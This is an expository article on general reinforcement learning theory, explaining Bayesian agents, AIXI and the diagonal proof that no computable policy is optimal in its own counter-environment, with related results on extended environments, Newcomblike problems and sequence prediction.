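# Why no computable agent can be optimal in an environment that runs its policy and rewards the opposite action

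## Agents, environments and hypothesis classes

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Most of the field makes simplifying assumptions about the environment, for instance that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past. General reinforcement learning drops such assumptions and allows any environment that a computer program could simulate. No program can learn to do well in all of these environments, because for any program that picks actions, one can write a second program that runs the first and rewards only the action the first does not pick.

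### The setting

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* maps every history to the next action, or to a probability distribution over actions. An *environment* maps a history and an action to the next observation and reward, or to a probability distribution over them. The agent and environment affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. Leike (2016) calls this the dualistic model in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* and acknowledges that it fits a chess program better than a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

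Suppose an agent has two actions, up and down, and receives no observations, only a reward of 0 or 1 at each step. In environment U, up gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and down does so with probability 1/3. In environment D, these probabilities are swapped. Apart from the names, U is the two-armed bandit that *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses to illustrate its definitions. Rewards in U and D don't depend on the history, but in other environments they can. The same paper describes an environment that gives a reward of 1 only if the agent correctly says whether the number of the current step is prime or composite, which it could do here by choosing up for "prime" and down for "composite".

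To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of future rewards. Fix a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The *value* of policy π in environment ν after history h is

V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) · E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

where E is the expectation when π acts in ν from h onwards. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a policy that earns 1 at every step has value 1. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight. In U, always pulling up has value 2/3, always pulling down has value 1/3, and tossing a fair coin has value 1/2.

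The *best attainable value*, V⋆(ν, h), is the highest value that any policy reaches in ν from h. It is 2/3 in U and 1 in the prime-number environment. Since "any policy" includes those written with full knowledge of ν, this standard compares a learner with policies that don't need to learn ν.

### Bayesian agents and the grain of truth

An agent that does not know whether it faces U or D can hold a probability for each and revise it as rewards come in. Its *hypothesis class* is the set of environments to which its prior w gives positive probability. Write ν(h) for the probability that ν produces the observations and rewards in h, given the actions in h. The *Bayesian mixture* ξ is the average of the whole class, weighted by the prior:

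ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) ν(h), summed over every ν in the class.

After history h, Bayes' rule gives each environment the posterior weight

w(ν|h) = w(ν) ν(h) / ξ(h).

Suppose U and D each start with weight 1/2, and the agent pulls up and receives 1. Then ξ(h) = 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/2, and the weight of U rises to (1/2 · 2/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. If the agent pulls up again and receives 1, the weight of U rises to 4/5. Each pull in this example either doubles or halves the odds of U against D.

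A *Bayes-optimal policy* is one with the highest value in ξ. Such a policy considers the information an action would give as well as its immediate reward, because better information raises later rewards. In the example, both actions give the same amount of information, so the Bayes-optimal policy chooses the one more likely to be better.

A Bayes-optimal agent can perform poorly if the true environment is missing from its class. Suppose that in the true environment, up gives reward 1 on odd steps, down gives reward 1 on even steps, and the other action gives 0. Take a Bayes-optimal agent that considers only U and D and breaks ties in favour of up. It chooses up at step 1, receives 1, and doubles its odds on U. It chooses up again at step 2, receives 0, and returns to even odds. This cycle repeats forever, so the agent averages 1/2 per step, while alternating between up and down would receive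 1 every time. The agent can never learn the true environment, because an environment with prior weight w(ν) = 0 has posterior weight 0 after every history.

In the *realizable* case, the prior gives the true environment positive probability. This condition is also called a *grain of truth*, a term from game theory. In games, the environment includes other players, so the prior must also cover their strategies.

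Proofs about Bayesian agents usually begin with the grain-of-truth condition, that the true environment μ has prior weight w(μ) > 0. Since the mixture ξ includes the term w(μ) μ(h), it follows that ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) μ(h) for every history h, so the mixture underestimates the true probability of a history by at most a factor of 1/w(μ). Leike then applies a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins to show that, with probability 1, the mixture's predictions about the entire future converge to the true ones, and so the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. If w(μ) = 0, the inequality reduces to ξ(h) ≥ 0 and the proof fails at the first step. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) analyses an agent that predicts its own future returns instead of modelling the environment, and its theorem assumes a similar condition.

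Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, accept that Bayesian agents typically work well only when the true environment is in their hypothesis class, but they consider this assumption weak when the class is enormous. The obvious choice for such a class is the set of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, motivate this choice by the thesis that the universe is computable, perhaps with the help of random noise, and Leike adds that current physical theories are computable.

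Even a grain of truth does not guarantee good behaviour, because the convergence covers only the policy the agent follows. Suppose the action *up* always gives reward 1/2, while *down* gives either 1 forever, with prior probability 1/20, or 0 forever, and γ = 0.9. Trying *down* once and then settling on the better action is worth 0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0.45 = 0.4775, while staying with *up* is worth 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tries *down*. If *down* gives 1, the agent forgoes half the attainable reward forever, even though it always estimates the value of its own policy correctly.

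### Two standards of eventual success

A learner has to make some mistakes before it knows where it is, so a reasonable standard concerns the long run. Lattimore and Hutter proposed two. Write hₜ for the history before step t. A policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

V⋆(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over the first t steps goes to 0. If π or μ is stochastic, the convergence must hold with probability 1 over the histories they generate together.

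In environment U, the strong standard requires the probability of pulling up to approach 1, while the weak standard only requires the fraction of steps spent on up to approach 1. A policy that pulls down whenever the step number is a perfect square, and up otherwise, meets the weak standard because squares become rare and the average gap goes to 0. It fails the strong standard because the gap is at least (1 − γ)/3 at every square step.

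Both standards measure the policy from the point it has reached. An agent that enters a state with no reward and no exit counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps. Because the standards are this lenient, failing to meet them is more serious.

These standards can be met. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) defines an idealized policy that meets the strong standard in all computable probabilistic environments, provided that the length of future it takes into account stays bounded. Kim and Lee use a slightly looser version, in which the gap only has to end up no larger than some chosen ε.

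### Three levels of computability

Whether a *program* can meet these standards depends on what programs can do, and it helps to separate three grades.

A function is *computable* if some program halts on every input and returns the right answer or, for a real-valued answer, an approximation to any requested precision. U, D and the prime-number environment are all computable because, for each, a short program takes the step number and the action and returns the probability of each reward.

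A function is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approximate it from below, with estimates that never decrease as the program runs longer and that converge to the true value. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this usual definition. The standard example is Ray Solomonoff's prior M, from 1964. M(x) is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with the string x when its program is generated by coin flips. A program can approximate M(x) by running all programs side by side and adding 2^(−ℓ) each time a program of length ℓ has printed x. The total never falls, but one never knows when it has stopped rising, because some short program that is still running may print x much later.

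A function is *limit-computable* if some program produces estimates that converge to it. The estimates may rise and fall along the way, and the program need not indicate how close they are. The probability that y comes next after x, M(xy)/M(x), is limit-computable. The estimates of M(xy) and M(x) both rise, so the estimated ratio can move either way, and Leike shows that no program approximates the ratio from below. Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computable function to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any point to get a provisional answer.

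### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal policy for a very large hypothesis class: all lower semicomputable environments. Its prior favours simple ones. Let K(ν) be the length of the shortest program that specifies ν, and let V(π, ν, ha) be the value of taking action a after history h and following π from then on. Then

AIXI(h) = arg maxₐ max_π Σ_ν w(ν|h) · V(π, ν, ha), with w(ν) proportional to 2^(−K(ν)).

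AIXI considers each action together with each plan for what to do afterwards. It calculates how much reward each combination would bring in every environment in the class and averages the results, giving more weight to environments that are simple and that made the history so far likely. It takes the action whose best plan has the highest average. The maximum over plans is outside the sum because the agent has to follow one plan without knowing which environment it is in.

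Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same average in terms of programs. The average includes every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards seen so far, given the actions taken, and a program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ). U, D, the prime-number environment and the alternating environment are all in the class, so AIXI gives each of them positive prior weight.

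AIXI is not computable, but theorists use it as an ideal against which to measure computable agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls it a theoretical gold standard for a single agent because its hypothesis class is arguably the most general. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, at the far end of a continuum that runs from human-level machines through superintelligence.

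### Diagonalization

Hutter's class includes environments that are only lower semicomputable, although the interest lies in computable ones, because no program can list all the total computable functions and nothing else. A total function is one that has a value for every input. The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. For any list f₁, f₂, f₃, … of total functions on the positive integers, the function g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 differs from every fᵢ at input i, so g is not on the list. For example, if the list begins with f₁(n) = n, f₂(n) = n² and f₃(n) = 7, the diagonal values f₁(1), f₂(2) and f₃(3) are 1, 4 and 7, and g begins 2, 5, 8. If a program generates the list by computing fᵢ(n) from i and n, then g is also computable, by running that program on (i, i) and adding 1. Any such list therefore leaves out a total computable function.

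The argument works only if every entry has a value. A program can list *all* programs, including those that run forever on some inputs. That list contains a program for g at some position k, but on input k the program needs its own output before it can add 1, so it never halts. This leaves g undefined at k, and there is no contradiction. Lower semicomputable environments can be undefined in a similar way, since some never produce the next observation and their probabilities therefore sum to less than 1. By including them, Hutter obtained a class that a program can list in full, which is impossible for the computable environments alone. The environment that runs a policy and rewards the opposite action applies the same construction to agents, with the policy in place of fᵢ and the reward for the opposite action in place of the added 1.

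## The environment that runs the policy and pays for the opposite action

Every deterministic computable policy π has a counter-environment, which offers at least two actions and returns a reward but no observations. At each step, the environment runs π on the history so far and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from π's and 0 if it is the same. Lattimore and Hutter use this environment to prove the second part of their Theorem 8. They say the proof contains no real new ideas and cite a 2006 paper by Shane Legg for the trick of using a policy's own program to build a bad environment for it.

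### The construction and its proof

As a program, the counter-environment is only a few lines longer than π itself:

```
function reward(history, action):
    predicted = π(history)       # run a copy of π's code
    if action ≠ predicted:
        return 1
    return 0
```

This environment, μ, is computable because the policy π halts on every history and comparing two actions adds only a short step, so the function that computes μ also halts on every input.

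The policy π gets no reward in μ. From any history h, π takes the action π(h). The environment runs the same code on h and gets the same action, since a deterministic program has one output per input, so the reward is 0. The same holds at every later step, so V(π, μ, h) = 0.

The highest possible value is 1, and a computable policy attains it in μ. This policy runs π on the history and then takes the first action, in some fixed order, that differs from π's choice, so it receives reward 1 at every step. The same holds from every history, including one in which the agent has received no reward for a million steps, so μ contains no traps that could explain π's failure.

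The gap V⋆(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) is therefore 1, the maximum, at every step. Its average over the first t steps is also 1 and does not approach 0. Since π could have been any computable deterministic policy, this proves the theorem that *no computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments.* No such policy can meet the strong standard either, since the strong standard implies the weak one.

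Lattimore and Hutter state the result only for deterministic computable environments. It also holds for any larger class, because a policy that fails in one environment fails the standard for every class containing that environment. It holds for any way of discounting the future, because π always earns the minimum reward while another policy always earns the maximum. Kim and Lee require only that the gap end up below some ε, but π fails that test too for every ε below 1. The theorem does not cover policies that choose at random.

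### Six rounds against a simple learner

Suppose a learner chooses between actions 0 and 1 in each round. One action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, so the learner can infer from its own reward which action was better. It counts how often each action has been better and picks the one with the higher count, or action 0 if the counts are equal. This is a reasonable way to learn in many environments. For example, if action 1 were better in a random 70 per cent of rounds, the learner would soon choose it almost every time.

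The table below shows the agent's first six rounds in its own counter-environment. The last two columns give the rewards of two other agents in the same environment.

| Round | Past wins of 0 / of 1 | Learner plays | Action that pays | Learner's reward | Always playing 0 | Playing 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 / 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
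| 4 | 1 / 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 / 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The counts are equal again after every second round, so the pattern repeats forever. The learner's choice depends only on which actions were rewarded in the past, so the rewarded actions are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, whichever agent is playing. An agent that never changes its action gets a reward of 1 on every other round. With γ = 0.9, always playing 0 has value 0.47 and always playing 1 has value 0.53. A program that alternates, starting with 1, has value 1 and doesn't need a copy of the learner.

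A learner that also looked for alternating patterns would do very well in the environment above. But it would be a different policy with its own counter-environment, which runs the whole policy, including the pattern detector, and rewards the opposite action. The theorem implies that every computable policy fails in some environment, but not that any single environment defeats every policy. With two actions, the counter-environment for π gives full reward to the policy that always does the opposite of π.

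### What the argument needs

The environment is written after π is finished and includes a copy of π's code. π does not refer to the environment, and the environment contains π but not itself, so neither program needs self-reference.

A programmer cannot make π optimal by having it read its own source code, construct its own counter-environment, and compute which action will be rewarded. To do this, π has to compute its own action on the current history, which is the computation it is already running. It calls itself endlessly and never returns an action, so it is not a computable policy. A time limit would stop the regress by making π take a default action after, say, a million steps. But the default is then π's action on that history, so the environment runs π to the end, obtains the default, and rewards a different action.

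The policy must halt on every history, including histories it would never produce itself. In the table, the alternating program begins by playing 1 and receiving 1. The learner always begins with 0, so it never reaches that history, but the environment must still run the learner on it to compute the next reward. If the learner looped forever on that history, the environment would deliver no reward and would not be computable.

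The proof also requires π to be computable. If no program computes π, no program can run it, and the counter-environment falls outside the class. The argument cannot be extended to all incomputable policies, because Lattimore and Hutter construct a deterministic one that meets the weak standard in all deterministic computable environments under the geometric discounting used here. Their policy resembles AIXI with an added schedule of exploration.

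Lattimore and Hutter need a different argument for incomputable policies. It proves the first part of the theorem, that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if the discount function is computable. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the environment always gives 1/2 for *up* and 0 for *down*. After some time T, a strongly optimal policy must never take *down* three times in a row, because each such run lowers its value by a fixed amount. Now change the environment so that, after T, three *downs* in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further *down*, starting with the third. The policy never unlocks this reward, so its value stays at or below 1/2, while always taking *down* is worth at least 0.81. The changed environment is computable even if the policy is not, because it contains only the number T and not the policy's code. In the third part of the theorem, Lattimore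 and Hutter show that no deterministic policy meets even the weak standard under a discount function that makes agents look further ahead as they age.

The reward function takes only the history and the action as inputs, so the counter-environment has the same form as the bandit environments U and D and has no access to the agent that is actually running. If a different agent takes over, the function still runs π and rewards departures from π. Its copy is accurate when the running agent is π, but for any other agent the function is just a complicated rule for assigning rewards.

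### Environments that receive the agent as an input

An environment can also have access to the running agent. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) calls this an *extended environment*. It takes the agent as an input, together with the history and the latest action, and returns the next observation and reward. It can run the agent on any history, real or invented. An ordinary agent can act in it without modification.

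The result changes if the environment runs the current agent instead of a fixed policy. Consider an extended environment that gives a reward of 1 if the action differs from what the current agent does on the current history. Every deterministic agent earns 0, since its action never differs from itself. They are therefore all optimal among deterministic agents, and the gap of 1 disappears. Lattimore and Hutter's proof works because their environment runs one fixed policy, so other policies can still earn the full reward.

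Extended environments can also distinguish between agents that no ordinary environment can. Alexander and colleagues give an example with two actions, a and b. One agent always takes a. Another always takes a except after one particular history in which it has already taken b. It never takes b before then, so that history never occurs, and the two agents behave identically in every ordinary environment, including counter-environments. An extended environment can start by running the agent on the impossible history and giving a reward of 1 only if the agent takes a, so the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.

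These environments measure how well an agent takes its own hypothetical behaviour into account. In one called Tempting Button, a button appears on a quarter of turns, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it. On the other turns the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent as if there were a button, and gives −1 if the copy pushes it and 1 if it does not. Always pushing earns −0.5 per turn on average, and never pushing earns 0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps. Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action, averaged −0.45. DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network, averaged −0.47. A2C and PPO, which adjust action probabilities directly, averaged −0.50 and −0.24. None came close to the better policy, because nothing in the history connects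 the losses on buttonless turns with pushing buttons on other turns.

Other environments in their collection are closer to the counter-environment:

- IgnoreRewards gives 1 if the agent acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been 0, and −1 otherwise. The experiments also used the *opposite* of each environment, with every reward multiplied by −1. The opposite of IgnoreRewards therefore pays for any action except the copy's. Unlike in the counter-environment, the copy is of whichever agent is playing, and it runs on an altered history. The alteration gives the agent a way to win, by acting differently on the two histories.
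- DeterminismInspector, which the first version of the paper (October 2021) describes, runs the agent again on the same input and rewards it for giving the same answer. With the signs reversed, this pays for differing from one's own copy on an unaltered history, and a deterministic agent loses at every step whatever it learns.
- AdversarialSequencePredictor makes the agent play a prediction game against a copy of itself.

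The first version also reports scores for a collection of 25 extended environments and their opposites. Each agent played each environment for 100,000 steps, and Alexander and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds. Including the opposites ensures that an agent that ignores its environment scores 0, because it loses in the opposite environment whatever it gains by luck in the original. The learners drew their random numbers from a shared list so that a copy with the same training would make the same choices.

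Alexander and colleagues then tried a modification they call the *reality check*. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action in the history. If so, it behaves as before; otherwise, it repeats its first action forever.

| Agent | Original score | With reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant action | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple rule: first action not yet punished after this observation | 0.76 | 0.71 |
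| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The reality check raised the scores of all four standard learners. In IgnoreRewards, for example, this happens because a Q-learner at some point takes an action it would not have taken without its past rewards. From then on, the history with zeroed rewards is impossible for the modified agent, so its copy repeats one action forever. The environment now just rewards that action and penalizes the others, so any Q-learner can learn to take it.

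These numbers are little evidence of how the learners compare, since each algorithm ran with a single group of settings. The simple rule scored best, which Alexander and colleagues take as a sign that their environments are unsophisticated. They admit that someone could design environments to penalize the reality check, though they consider such environments contrived. The final version of the paper has a somewhat harder test, which adds IgnoreRewards to CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In effect, the agent has two joysticks that steer the cart identically, and it loses reward if it uses a different joystick from the one it would have used had its past rewards all been 0. Alexander and colleagues ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes, ten times each, and the reality check improved both significantly. It did so again when they combined CartPole with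 an environment that rewards an agent for acting as if its learning rate were half as large.

The reality check does not help the agent in an ordinary counter-environment. The modified agent never finds an impossible action in its own real history, so it acts exactly as the original did and earns 0. The check does make the environment easier for other agents. Suppose a new counter-environment runs the six-round learner with the reality check added. An agent that plays 1 in the first round earns 1 and creates a history that the modified learner could not have produced. The environment's copy of the learner then repeats its first action, 0, forever, so the agent can collect the full reward by playing 1 every time.

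### When reward depends on the learner's current probabilities

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a narrower kind of dependence, in which rewards depend on the action and on the probabilities with which the agent is currently choosing its actions. They call these probabilities the agent's policy. We call them the *mix* here, because a policy in the theorem's sense includes the whole learning rule and does not change as the agent learns. In their self-driving car example, if other drivers know that a certain model rarely takes risks, they cut in front of it more often, so careful driving takes more time when it is the car's known habit than when it is a rare exception.

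The case closest to the counter-environment is *Death in Damascus*, a problem from a 1976 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and has already chosen the city where he predicts you will be. In Bell and colleagues' version, the prediction is a random draw from the agent's own mix. The agent receives 0 if it goes to the predicted city and 10 if it goes to the other one. If it chooses Damascus with probability p, its expected reward is

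p · 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) · 10p = 20p(1 − p).

Choosing either city for certain earns 0, and the best mix is an even one, which earns 5.

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward of each action and favour the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose such a learner leans towards Damascus. Death then goes to Damascus more often, so Aleppo has the higher expected reward and the learner's estimates shift towards it. A mix of actions that causes no such shift is *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it uses has the highest expected reward when the environment responds to that same mix. Bell and colleagues prove that any mix a learner converges to is ratifiable if the learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing almost entirely by them. They also prove that a ratifiable mix always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the mix.

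In Death in Damascus only the even mix is ratifiable. An ε-greedy learner cannot settle on that mix, because it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and explores with probability ε, which shrinks over time. It therefore never converges if it keeps exploring. Its expected reward is also low. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 0.2, against 5 for the even mix. The reward is low even if the learner visits both cities equally often in the long run, because its next move is nearly certain at any given moment. The learner in the six-round table has the same weakness, and never wins even though it plays each action exactly half the time.

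A *softmax* learner can do better. It gives every action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated reward, and a parameter called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the problem in which the reward for going to Aleppo when Death is there too is 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable mix, which is also the best one, chooses Aleppo with probability 2/3. Over at least 20,000 runs for each cooling schedule, the learner reliably converged to this mix if the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate changed abruptly when the temperature fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds.

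Slow cooling is not always enough for a learner to converge. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, but the rewards push a learner near that mix away from it. They prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges to it. They suspect the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own mix, when a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. They could not prove it, but in five runs an ε-greedy learner swung between the three moves in longer and longer cycles.

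Learners can also converge to a ratifiable mix that is not the best one. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing a smaller prize. Before the player chooses, a predictor fills the opaque box only if it expects the player to take that box alone. In Bell and colleagues' version, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But for any fixed mix, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so always taking both is the only ratifiable mix and the only one to which these learners can converge.

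Alexander and colleagues got the opposite result in their own Newcomb environment, where standard learners quickly came to take one box. The findings are compatible because the predictors differ. Alexander and colleagues' predictor is a copy of the agent with the same training and random numbers, so its prediction always matches the action, and an agent that takes one box always finds it full. Bell and colleagues' predictor draws separately from the same probabilities as the agent, so the agent's action in any given round carries no extra information about what the box contains.

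### Later experiments

A tendency towards ratifiable behaviour also appears in a large language model. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports on Kimi K2.6 after reinforcement learning in games against a twin. The twins do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but defecting gives a higher payoff against any fixed opponent, so it is the only ratifiable choice. After training, the model was more sympathetic to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes and so recommends defecting. The change extended to abstract questions about decision theory.

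Bell and colleagues' theorem applies to learners that assign values to single actions. An agent that assigns a value to each mix of actions can avoid the problem. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. For each candidate mix, it calculates the lowest expected reward under the possibilities it considers, then chooses the mix with the highest result. They tested it on a Newcomb problem with prizes of 10 and 1, where the predictor reads the agent's mix and has an accuracy α between 0.5 (guessing) and 1 (perfect). Taking one box is best when 10(2α − 1) exceeds 1, which means α is above 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent consistently chose the best mix on both sides of this threshold. Aryal and colleagues say the same method is optimal in Death in Damascus.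 But their agent knew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tests its planning and not its ability to learn that a predictor exists.

Two other studies put language models in games where predictable players tend to lose. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), the models play repeated rock-paper-scissors against a program that has access to the probabilities of their next move. If a model puts 90 per cent on rock, the program plays paper. Like an extended environment, the program responds to whichever model is playing, and only an even mix of moves gives it no advantage. Models trained further to be helpful and safe did worse than the base models they came from. To explain this, the study measures how deterministic each model is by the probability of its most likely move.

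*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests language models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The player who wants them to differ is like an agent facing its own counter-environment. The models had trouble choosing the right probabilities and following them. When they could see their past choices, they tended to alternate, fill quotas, or stick with one action. With a random number generator, every model closely followed the probabilities it was asked to use, but having the tool did not ensure that a model used it or chose good probabilities.

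An opponent in this game doesn't need access to the model's code. It can earn more than the game's equilibrium payoff after observing relatively few of the model's choices, and further observations bring it closer to the best possible response. *Do Language Models Mix?* adds that what an opponent learns against one copy of a model could be used against other copies running under similar prompts.

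## The same argument for programs that predict sequences

The argument against computable agents has an older form, in which the learner takes no actions and receives no rewards. The learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and before each bit it gives a probability that the bit will be 1. A *predictor* is a rule that maps every finite sequence of bits to such a probability. If a program generates the sequence, the probability that a good predictor gives to the correct next bit should approach 1.

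### Putnam's two demands

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted formal rules that define how strongly a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963), Hilary Putnam argued that no such definition could be adequate. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) restates the argument as a conflict between two demands on a predictor. The predictor should eventually detect every computable pattern, because Carnap's logic aimed to reconstruct human inductive practice, which Putnam thought could eventually discern any such pattern. The predictor should also be computable, because otherwise it would not be a method that anyone could follow.

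One of Putnam's examples was a row of objects in which the prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing inductive methods could establish such a law, so an adequate inductive logic had to be able to as well. Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Carnap proposed to consider only "laws of finite span", in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it.

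### The sequence that defeats a predictor

No predictor meets both requirements. Given any computable predictor, the following function produces a sequence that the predictor fails on. The function starts from the empty sequence and adds one bit at a time.

```
function next_bit(sequence):
    p = predictor(sequence)     # probability that the next bit is 1
    if p > 1/2:
        return 0
    return 1
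```

The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its probability for the correct bit never approaches 1. But the sequence is computable because the predictor is, so the predictor fails to learn a computable sequence, which violates the first demand. Leike and Hutter call this the *adversarial sequence* for the predictor.

The table below shows the construction for Laplace's rule of succession. After n bits, of which k were 1s, this rule predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2).

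| Bit | Probability of 1 | Actual bit | Probability of the actual bit | Probability of the sequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1/30 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/60 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 1/140 |

The result is the same alternating sequence that defeated the simple learner in its counter-environment. Carnap's restriction to laws of finite span allows this sequence, since each bit depends only on the one before.

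The code assumes that a probability can be compared with 1/2 exactly. A program that can compute the probability only to a chosen precision may never determine whether it is exactly 1/2 or slightly more. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) avoids this problem by using approximations. The program computes the probability to within some small ε and picks the bit that looks less likely. The predictor then gives each chosen bit a probability of at most 1/2 + ε, so the probability still never approaches 1.

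A common way to score predictors is *log loss*, which is −log₂ p when the predictor gave the actual bit probability p. The loss is 0 when p = 1 and 1 when p = 1/2. On its adversarial sequence, a predictor has a total loss of at least n over the first n bits. A predictor written with knowledge of that sequence has no loss, so the difference between their losses grows without limit.

Putnam thought that a different kind of method could meet both demands. In the *hypothetico-deductive method*, scientists propose hypotheses over time and predict with the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, the data eventually refute every false one proposed before it, and the method then adopts the true hypothesis and keeps it.

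This method is computable only if someone else supplies the proposals. Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour made this objection in 1994, and Sterkenburg develops it. A stream of proposals that includes every computable hypothesis and no defective ones is incomputable, for the same reason that no program can list exactly the total computable functions. If a program generates the proposals instead, the program and the method together form a computable predictor, which has an adversarial sequence like any other. Kelly and colleagues also asked why Putnam allowed his favoured method this outside help but not Carnap's. A Bayesian given the same hypotheses could learn the true one just as well.

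### Why a computable mixture leaves the sequence out

A Bayesian predictor uses a mixture ξ of hypotheses about the sequence and gives the next bit the probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x is the sequence so far. Suppose ξ is computable, and let z be its adversarial sequence. The probability that ξ gives to the first n bits of z is the product of the probabilities it gives to each bit in turn. None of these is more than 1/2, so

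ξ(z₁…zₙ) ≤ 2^(−n).

Now suppose that z is one of the hypotheses in the mixture and has prior weight w > 0. This hypothesis gives probability 1 to the first n bits of z, so it contributes w to the total:

ξ(z₁…zₙ) ≥ w.

The two inequalities cannot both hold for every n. If w = 2^(−20), they are compatible for the first 20 bits, but at bit 21 the mixture would have to give the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−20) and at most 2^(−21). A smaller positive weight only delays the contradiction. For w = 2^(−1000), it occurs at bit 1,001. The weight of z must therefore be 0.

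One example is a mixture with weight 1/2 on the hypothesis that every bit is 1 and weight 1/2 on a fair coin. It assigns probability 3/4 to the first bit being 1, so the adversarial sequence starts with 0. That rules out the all-ones hypothesis, so the mixture assigns probability 1/2 to every later bit being 1. The code returns 1 when the probability is 1/2, so the full sequence is 0111…. The mixture never learns this pattern, even though it is very simple.

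One could add 0111… as a third hypothesis and give it some of the coin's weight. After an initial 0, the new mixture would assign a probability slightly above 1/2 to the second bit being 1. The new adversarial sequence therefore has 0 as its second bit, which refutes the third hypothesis, and 1s from then on. This sequence, 00111…, has no weight in the new mixture. Every such addition produces a new mixture with a different adversarial sequence.

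A computable predictor can still gain something from being Bayesian. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* shows that if some program can learn to extrapolate every sequence in a class, then a Bayesian program can too. Some of these classes, however, cannot be learned by any program that goes through a list of hypotheses and uses the first that fits. In general, the Bayesian programs cannot become highly confident in their predictions, however much data they see, and they cannot use priors that reflect everything they know about which sequences are possible.

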